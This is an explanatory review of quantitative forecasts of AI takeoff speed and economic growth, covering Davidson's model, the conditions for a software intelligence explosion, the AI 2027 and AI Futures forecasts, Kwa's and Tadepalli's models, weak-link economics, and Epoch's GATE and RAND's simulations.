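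Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even a limited gain in output can mean very fast growth if it comes quickly. In Davidson's model, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output. A doubling adds 1.4 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over 50 years, and 15 points if it happens over five. So although bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, they don't by themselves rule out a few years of explosive growth.

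Davidson mainly times takeoff by what AI can do, so bottlenecks in research matter more to his estimate than bottlenecks in the economy. He makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs working with a fixed stock of equipment could speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

Software research might also run short of chips for experiments. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson at first gave 85% odds that software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI did all the research. He lowered this to 70% to account for the possible shortage, then to 65% because some new algorithms may be better only on larger computers.

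His evidence for that last adjustment was a comparison of two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. Stockfish led by about 1,000 rating points at the old level of computing power and 800 at a level a hundred times higher, which suggests that better algorithms didn't depend on better hardware. But Stockfish could match Fritz with a hundredth of the computing power at the old level and a five-hundredth at the higher one, which suggests that the algorithms helped more when hardware was better.

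### Evidence for the growth theory

The model uses semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress gets harder and research effort has to keep growing to sustain it. One critic objected that this theory has little empirical support, so a forecast that relies on it should count as weak evidence. Davidson answered that he knew of no better method and that the theory fits the data better than its rivals. He argued that extending past trends would underestimate the pace of progress if research effort started growing faster.

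That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the forecast reliable. Davidson estimated that human research effort was growing by about 20% a year in software and about 4% in chips. In his simulations, AI multiplies that effort several times over within a few years. He therefore used a wide range for the returns to research, but that doesn't help if the relationship between effort and progress itself changes.

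Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* questioned the returns to adding researchers. Using the model's best-guess settings, he thought duplicated work among competing companies would delay full automation from 2040 to 2045. Kokotajlo found a delay of only two or three years with settings he preferred. He also objected that an AI assistant that doubles every researcher's speed creates no extra duplication, unlike hiring twice as many people. That seems right for assistants, though less clearly for thousands of AI researchers working separately.

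Kannegieter also argued that the model leaves out the supply of good training data, and that a war over Taiwan could set chip production back by 20 months. These are mainly reasons to expect AGI later. They would lengthen the takeoff only if a data shortage or the war happened during it.

### Whether the gap is too small

Schneider-Joseph's most serious criticism concerned the 10,000-fold gap. He compared cognitive work to a landscape in which the height of each task is its difficulty for AI relative to its difficulty for people. The gap depends on how far the highest peak rises above the low ground. Evidence from brain size or IQ comes from comparing people, who find roughly the same tasks hard, so it misses much of that variation. It can give only a minimum for the gap, which could be far larger. He argued that the largest of several such minimums should count most, and that they shouldn't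 be averaged.

Davidson largely accepts the point about brains. He notes that such comparisons place intelligence on a single scale, and that AI's unusual strengths might let it automate 20% of tasks long before the rest. Some language benchmarks already seem to need 10,000 times as much compute as others, and he expects tasks across the economy to vary more. He still kept 10,000 as his best guess, because the brain evidence and the difficulty of partly automating a job suggest a smaller gap. Schneider-Joseph's argument is stronger on this point. With human investment alone, each further factor of ten in the gap would add about two and a half years to takeoff, or perhaps one year once AI helps.

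Schneider-Joseph nevertheless thought there was a good chance of a faster takeoff than Davidson forecast, because he doubted that the model could represent sudden algorithmic advances. He cited a comparison of two language model designs in which the newer one, the transformer, had a larger advantage in larger training runs. If that trend continued, the benefit of switching to the transformer would be about 150 times greater for a training run of 10^36 operations than for one of 10^24, whereas Davidson's model gives a software improvement the same value at every scale.

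Another critic noticed that the code derives the compute needed for every level of automation from the AGI requirement and the gap between the 20% level and AGI. If a user raises the AGI requirement 1,000-fold and leaves the 20% level unchanged, the code cuts the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks to about a twelfth, and the investment boom begins two and a half years sooner. Davidson replies that if tasks are more spread out above the 20% level, they are probably more spread out below it too. That may be true, but a user who changes their mind only about the hardest tasks will still get a different forecast for the easiest ones.

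### How the 2023 inputs have fared

Investment in AI took off earlier than Davidson expected. His median date for this "wake-up" was 2036, with a 10% chance of it happening by mid-2026. By early 2026, American investment in AI data centres and hardware had already reached 1.4% of GDP. He assumed wake-up would require AI that could do 6% of tasks and add about $3 trillion a year to world GDP, but the market for generative AI was only about $200 billion a year. Either AI can already do far more than customers pay for, or investors didn't wait until it could do 6% of tasks.

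His assumption about software also looks too cautious. He assumed efficiency would double every two and a half years, although the image recognition measurements he cited showed doubling times of 10 and 16 months. He chose the slower rate because algorithms for AGI might improve more slowly than algorithms for a narrow test. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

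Forecasters' dates have moved towards the early end of his distribution. The 2026 Metaculus forecast for AGI is November 2030, which is between his 10th and 20th percentiles. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to make all human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, which would be earlier than 2029, his 10th percentile for automating software and chip research.

Economic growth has not sped up to match. Five years before full automation, world product in the median simulation doubles every 8.4 years, or grows about 8.6% a year. If full automation were coming in 2031, the world economy should have been growing at roughly that rate in 2026, but the IMF projected growth of 3.1% that year. Davidson had warned that his growth figures were too high, because firms in his model start using AI as soon as it is capable enough.

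A new run starting from 2026 would have to discard the draws in which the investment boom is still years away. In many of those, AGI needs an enormous amount of compute, so takeoffs in the remaining draws would probably be shorter, as they were when Davidson tried lower AGI requirements.

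## Timing the takeoff by the automation of AI research

Erdil's and Davidson's models both include the world economy. Several newer models leave it out and follow a single leading AI company, with its chips and its researchers. They typically measure takeoff from when AI takes over some part of the company's research to when it reaches superintelligence, regardless of how world product changes in that time.

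This narrower view makes sense if most of a takeoff comes from better software. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. A takeoff lasting months would therefore run mostly on existing chips and would need a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone.

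### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if research output rises faster than new ideas become harder to find.

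Economists summarise this race in one number, the returns to research: how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (Papers often call it r, but it has nothing to do with Erdil's rate parameter.) If the returns are 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 71% as long. If the returns are 0.8, each doubling needs 2.4 times as much research, and even with twice the researchers it takes 19% longer. The general rule is:

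length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/returns − 1)

This ratio is below 1 whenever the returns are above 1, which is the condition for a software intelligence explosion.

The table below compares a ratio of 0.7 with a ratio of 1.2. In both cases the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Total time at a ratio of 0.7 | Total time at a ratio of 1.2 |
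|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4-fold | 10.2 months | 13.2 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 13.1 months | 21.8 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 16.6 months | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 19.4 months | 13 years |
| 20 | 1,000,000-fold | 20.0 months | 93 years |

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 20 months (6 / (1 − 0.7)), however many doublings occur. This is a singularity in the model, and Erdil's equation with B = 0.5 gives almost the same curve. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

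On the fast path, the length of the takeoff hardly depends on how large a gain is needed to reach superintelligence. Someone who underestimates that gain by a factor of a thousand, and so expects ten doublings instead of twenty, will underestimate the takeoff by about two and a half weeks. On the slow path, the same mistake makes the estimate 80 years too short. The length of the first doubling matters on both paths, since halving it halves every figure in the table.

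### Fitting several years of progress into one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this condition to make a forecast in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a paper for Forethought. Their clock starts when AI can do all of AI research. They sampled three inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** When AI takes over the research, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
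- **The returns to research.** These start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The room for improvement.** Software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

They count each tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of progress, because better software and more chips have together increased it about tenfold a year recently. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

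The returns are hard to estimate precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several published estimates alongside a new one. The last column below converts each central estimate into a ratio between successive doublings.

| Evidence | Returns to research | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 |
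| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision (a later estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That is the most relevant field, but it is one estimate.

Davidson and Houlden's 60% and 20% are further apart than their median inputs would suggest. If software efficiency doubles every 8.4 months under human researchers, as one estimate for language models implies, an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about a month. If the returns then stayed at 1.2, three years of progress would take six and a half months, and ten years of progress would take nine and a half months.

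Davidson doesn't expect the returns to stay at that level. Ten years of progress on this scale is a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, comparable to all the progress ever made in computing hardware. He thinks there is a good chance the returns would fall below 1 along the way, particularly if the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the supply of chips for their experiments.

The room for improvement is the least well supported of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden considered how far software might surpass the human brain. It might do so, for example, because the brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant to any given job. For some of the other possible gains, they asked people with relevant expertise to guess.

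One critic complained that the paper applied a formal model and random sampling to quantities about which almost nothing is known, and that readers would overestimate how much evidence supported the results. Davidson replied that he had rounded the results to one significant figure, and that an explicit model lets other people change the assumptions and see how the results change. He also added warnings to the paper, including one that the limits remain massively uncertain. The critic's point applies mainly to the ten-year figure. Even the lowest estimate of the limits allows six years of progress, so the three-year figure depends more on the returns and the initial speed-up.

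### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland made their forecast for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. This milestone is stricter than the Automated Coder (AC) because the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI coders for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder.

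For each step after that, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI or extra computing power for training. Then they estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
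| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

The first multiplier is much smaller than the speed-up in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. People would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results, so research as a whole would go only five times as fast.

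The later multipliers shorten 19 years of human work to nine months at 25 times the human pace, or to one month at 250 times. The median forecast for that step is four months.

The four-year estimate for the first step combines several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 15% odds that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They gave 25% odds that it would need only new training environments, which would cost no more than the old ones and which human engineers could build in about two years. They gave 30% odds that the training would need much more computing power and 30% that the missing skills would need a scientific breakthrough, and allowed about five years in either case.

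The forecast's median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, but the forecast is consistent with almost any takeoff longer than three months. Its 80% interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. For the last step alone, its estimate of human working time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff afterwards. It has three stages:

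1. **Coding.** AI takes over more and more of a company's programming until it reaches the AC milestone. To date this, the modellers extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate.
2. **Research taste.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the company's best human researcher.
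3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. ASI arrives during this stage, if the process gets that far.

The same equations apply throughout. A company's coding labour and experiment compute (the computing power it sets aside for experiments) determine how many experiments it can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Together, these inputs improve software efficiency, which makes the AI better at both coding and research taste. Each further gain in software efficiency takes more research than the last.

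Once coding is automated, adding coders soon makes little difference, because they are all waiting for the same chips to run experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so the fastest takeoffs in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) depend on it. According to a summary in the discussion of that paper, the model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the research taste of a median one, and AI taste can rise well beyond that.

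The modellers therefore ask whether better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating, with no extra chips and no further help from coding. In the median case it could not, because effective compute has to double about four times for taste to double once, and by then further progress is 2.4 times as hard. The next doubling of research speed therefore takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, though, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes at most 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 forecast.

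Takeoff can still be fairly quick when taste alone falls short, because the company keeps buying chips. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave these figures for the time from AC to ASI, using his own parameter values:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | 2 years |

He shortened the model's takeoffs because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to arrive than better software, so he changed the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. He also thinks that companies with a vast supply of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. He still allows for a much longer takeoff, and in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* he put his 80th percentile at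 ten years or perhaps a bit more.

Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and had a median of a year and a half. He trusts the model less on how long takeoff lasts than on when it starts. In the near term, he expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than new data.

The new model has a slower median takeoff than the AI 2027 forecast, although it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the earlier median. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old forecast only guessed at this implicitly, while the new model bases it on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. That is better evidence, though other skills may be a poor guide to taste. The new model also makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, because growth in computing power keeps progress going when the software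 feedback is weak. Takeoffs tend to be faster in the simulations where automated coding comes early.

### The August 2026 revision

In the December version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project accounted for the time needed to train new models by simulating the leading company's training run, and the modeled takeoff became somewhat slower overall.

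The forecasters also reconsidered their estimates of research taste after seeing early results from a new evaluation. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves by about 10%, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own parameter values for the first time, chose higher figures for both. Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly taste improves was already about 30% higher than Lifland's new one.

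The forecasters use nearly the same model, but these small differences in their central values put them on opposite sides of the condition for an explosion. If only these two numbers change in December's median case, Lifland's new values lower the ratio between successive doublings from 1.2 to about 1.07, so progress driven by taste alone would still slow down. Halstead's and Kokotajlo's values both lower the ratio to about 0.9, so progress would accelerate.

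Halstead then adjusted the simulated takeoffs directly. His adjustments apply to the time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

- **A cap.** Each simulation gets a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. This stands in for AI's work on designing and making chips, which the model omits.
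- **A floor.** A quarter of simulations get a minimum length of six months, to allow for delays that nobody has thought to include.

The cap removes a quarter of the takeoffs longer than two years, half of those longer than five years and three quarters of those longer than ten years. The floor removes a quarter of those shorter than six months. These round numbers are plainly guesses. But the need for retraining is a delay of this kind that was left out until August, so it is reasonable to allow for another omission.

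### A model without an explosion

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated. It has 33 parameters, and in February 2026 he published an alternative with eight. Its main equation is:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly research gets harder. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do 99% of research tasks, the human researchers contribute as much as 100 times their number would without AI.

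Software progress speeds up much less than labour grows, because labour is raised to the power α. Near the middle of Kwa's range, α is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes software progress only 2.5 times as fast.

The feedback is too weak for a software intelligence explosion under any of Kwa's parameter values. As f approaches 1, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to S^(−v), where v measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. The labour term therefore grows as S^(αv). For progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips, αv would have to exceed β, but under Kwa's values αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

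AI still becomes extremely powerful in this model, because the supply of chips and researchers keeps growing. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. In his median simulation, it can do 99% of them in 2032, six or seven years later. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

Kwa made several deliberately conservative assumptions. For instance, AI never automates all of the research, and research taste is not a separate skill that can go far beyond the human level. He presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how long takeoff lasts, and accepts that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model implies. The result is best read as a slow case that shows how much could happen even without an explosion. We can't use it to judge whether an explosion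 is likely, because the assumptions rule one out.

### Better AI researchers and more of them

Many growth models treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI thinks this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

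Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per chip. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster, but the project can go only as fast as people do the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

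Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The rates are on a logarithmic scale and correspond to growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He then counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that comes from better software, allows for how far AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, and gets returns of 3.45.

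Both central estimates pass the test, but both are uncertain. Across 200,000 random draws, the results were:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

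An explosion in this sense can be slow. Efficiency now doubles about every nine months. With returns of 1.07, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the one before, even if extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, so reaching the model's singularity takes about 17 years. It would take about two years if automation first made research eight times as fast, the median in Davidson and Houlden's paper. The condition for an explosion only determines whether progress keeps accelerating, so a takeoff forecast also needs an estimate of the initial speed.

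Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion. He also leaves out AI with research taste far beyond the human level, which could cause one, except where that taste counts as greater efficiency. In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute is the main constraint on takeoff and such taste is the main driver. The 49% therefore measures something different from the 38% of simulations in which taste alone is enough, and their similarity is little reason to trust either.

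### How much depends on single parameters

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model was that one badly defined parameter could move the AC milestone from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. He doubted that anyone could estimate it well, partly because it is unclear what a time horizon of several years means. For example, a person on a three-year project gets feedback from a manager, but the definition doesn't specify how much the AI should get.

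A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found that raising the same parameter from 0.90 to 1.00 also lengthened takeoff, measured from AC to ASI, from 2.7 years to more than four. The modellers replied that this happened mainly because the change delayed the start of takeoff until computing power would be growing more slowly. When they used a different parameter to delay AC by about the same amount, takeoff also lasted a little over four years. They had also published a sensitivity analysis and designed their website to let users change the five most influential parameters.

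The August revision addresses part of the criticism. The forecasters now also estimate the date of AC from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers, and they give the time horizon less weight than the speed-up.

The AI 2027 forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive had a related problem. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal noticed that in one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. Another critic changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coders was still 2026. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such forecasts have little value.

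Any takeoff model with a constant ratio below 1 has the same property, which is why the earlier example reached a million-fold gain only weeks after a thousand-fold gain. This property isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes the ratio far more important than the definition of superintelligence, and nobody has measured the ratio directly.

The least certain parameters in the AI Futures Model concern what happens after coding is automated. One is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, for which the modellers' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. Another is the value of very high research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times as good at this, the model's basic formula makes one nine standard deviations above the median 50 times as good. Kwa said he had no idea whether that was right. The modellers replied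 that the full model also limits how good taste can become. They also cited a survey with 12 responses as rough support for the formula within the human range, which an AI on its way to superintelligence would soon exceed.

Kwa's simpler model removes these parameters by leaving out superhuman taste, which amounts to assuming that it has no effect. His dates for automation may well be more robust, but they can't be used to estimate the part of takeoff that taste would control. Lifland thinks the speed at which AI's research taste improves is the most important number for a fast takeoff, and told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. He suggested testing how well AI systems can predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them.

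## Allowing for the time AI takes to spread through the economy

An AI company could go from automated coding to superintelligence while world economic output hardly changed. In models that follow a single company, the takeoff would then be complete. Anyone forecasting economic growth also has to estimate how long capable AI takes to change production in the rest of the world.

The estimate starts with individual tasks. AI raises the output of a task only once it can do the work, there are enough chips and machines to run it, firms have reorganised around it, and the law allows it. The effect therefore begins when the last of these conditions is met. Suppose AI can do a task in 2028, the law permits it in 2029, there are enough chips in 2030, and firms have reorganised by 2033. The separate delays of one, two and five years overlap, so the total delay is five years rather than eight. The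 estimator then needs a production function, an equation that calculates total output from the amount of each task done.

### Where the delays come from

Electric motors are the usual precedent for slow adoption. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines. Motors could go anywhere, but owners had to rearrange the building to benefit, and such changes took decades, according to a version of the economist Chad Jones's argument reposted by survival8 (2026).

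Building chip factories also takes time. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. It assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year, so owners have to replace nearly a third of their stock annually to keep it from shrinking. Physical work also requires robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000, though mass production could lower that considerably.

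Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the data that companies may train on, or require human supervision of AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also note that England tried from the 1780s to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. This is decent evidence that a valuable technology eventually spreads, but weaker evidence that it spreads without a long delay. Even a partly effective rule that holds for five years would more than double the length of a three-year takeoff.

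### A weak link, worked by hand

Suppose a product requires ten tasks in fixed proportion, and 100 workers are divided equally among them. AI then does nine of the tasks for free. If all 100 workers move to the tenth task, which previously had ten, output rises tenfold. Better AI on the other nine tasks can't raise output further, because the tenth task is now a weak link that limits it. If the other 90 workers can't learn the tenth task, output doesn't rise at all.

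The limit is looser when producers can partly make up for a scarce task by using more of the plentiful ones. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the gain:

gain in output = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can't do, and ρ is a negative number that measures how well tasks can replace one another (unrelated to the ρ in Erdil's smooth transition). Values near zero mean substitution is fairly easy, and very large negative values mean tasks must be done in nearly fixed proportions. If workers can't change tasks, the exponent becomes 1/ρ.

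| ρ | Gain if 10% of tasks remain and workers can move | Gain if 10% remain and workers can't move | Gain if 25% remain and workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 345-fold | 35-fold | 34-fold |
| −1 | 100-fold | 10-fold | 16-fold |
| −2 | 32-fold | 3.2-fold | 8-fold |
| Fixed proportions | 10-fold | None | 4-fold |

Estimates of how easily American firms substitute machines for labour imply a ρ between −0.14 and −1.2. Such values would make the tenfold limit much too strict, but substituting machines for workers is not the same as substituting one task for another. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, far too few to make 90% of tasks free.

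A gain of this size counts as a takeoff only if it arrives quickly enough. The next table shows the average yearly growth it would add.

| Time over which the gain arrives | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% | 151% |
| 10 years | 26% | 58% |
| 20 years | 12% | 26% |
| 30 years | 8% | 17% |

Even at a constant pace of automation, growth rises steeply towards the end, which the averages do not show. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of all tasks each year, and that tasks are again needed in fixed proportion and workers can move freely to the remaining ones. Output grows by 5% in the first year, by 11% as automation goes from 50% to 55%, and by 33% as it goes from 80% to 85%. On Davidson's output measure, which runs from 5% growth to 20%, this takeoff lasts about 14 years.

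### How much weak links slow growth

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones notes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, since someone still has to decide what to calculate.

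In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that growth should be at least 30% by then, because automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Their other scenarios are far slower. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a version of their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

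Both sides can accept the arithmetic of weak links and still disagree about how fast automation will advance. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split in forecasts generally, with high forecasters assuming AGI and low forecasters assuming slow adoption and considering only what recent models can do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Much of that range exists because forecasters have different technologies in mind, so the average of their estimates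 would not be a sensible forecast for either technology.

### Epoch's GATE model

*GATE* calculates investment, automation and growth together. It has three parts:

1. **AI development.** Spending on chips, chip research and software research increases the world's effective compute.
2. **Automation.** Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", which do the tasks that AI has already learned.
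3. **The economy.** People, digital workers, machines and natural resources produce output, and some of that output pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how automation will go.

The planner pays more per chip the faster it expands its stock of computing hardware. The increase depends on two uncertain parameters, an exponent, which the modellers set above 2, and a time scale. With an exponent of 3 and a time scale of one year, chosen here for illustration, the price per chip within a year is 1.3 times normal if the stock grows by 30%, 2.3 times if it doubles, and seven times if it quadruples. The cost of factories and other machines also rises with the speed of expansion, but less steeply.

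Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks. The weak-link formula helps explain why growth can be this fast with so little automation. With ρ at −0.65, making 30% of tasks free multiplies the effective supply of labour by about 2.5. If that happens over five years, the supply grows by about 20% a year.

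Epoch's summary of *GATE* gives growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year during automation, with most of the gains arriving over roughly a decade. In the default run, growth is already 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tried adding three obstacles:

- Companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it.
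- Investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

With all three obstacles in place, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. It still passes 30% around full automation.

The investment figures are a good reason not to treat these paths as forecasts. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world product. Adding the first two obstacles lowers that share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons why actual spending is lower, including expected regulation and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but they can't identify the main one. They think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that investors know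 about obstacles the model leaves out.

*GATE* leaves out one such obstacle, the delay while firms learn to use AI. It also assumes that software can replace workers in physical jobs without robots. Both simplifications make its takeoff too short. But it also omits AI's contribution to technology outside computing, which would speed up growth. Epoch AI says the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts.

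### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, it can replace them, and firms can create more AI workers by buying more computing power.

Sytsma simulated both economies 1,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. An AI worker could be as productive as one to ten people, and the share of GDP spent on computing hardware ranged from 0.3% to 10%. The number of AI workers a given amount of hardware could support varied by a factor of a thousand. The year when AI could begin to multiply faster than the hardware it ran on ranged from 2026 to 2030.

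| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Agent World's lead over Tool World, in percentage points | 3.8 | 2.6 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few extreme runs account for much of that gap. If each economy grew at its median rate, Agent World's would be only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows faster in 2% of runs, because Agent World has too little computing power and inefficient AI workers in those runs.

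The two economies start to separate within 10 to 15 years in most runs. It takes that long to accumulate enough hardware and AI researchers. Sytsma assumes a frictionless transition in which AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, with no weak links in production, so any delay in adoption would add to that time.

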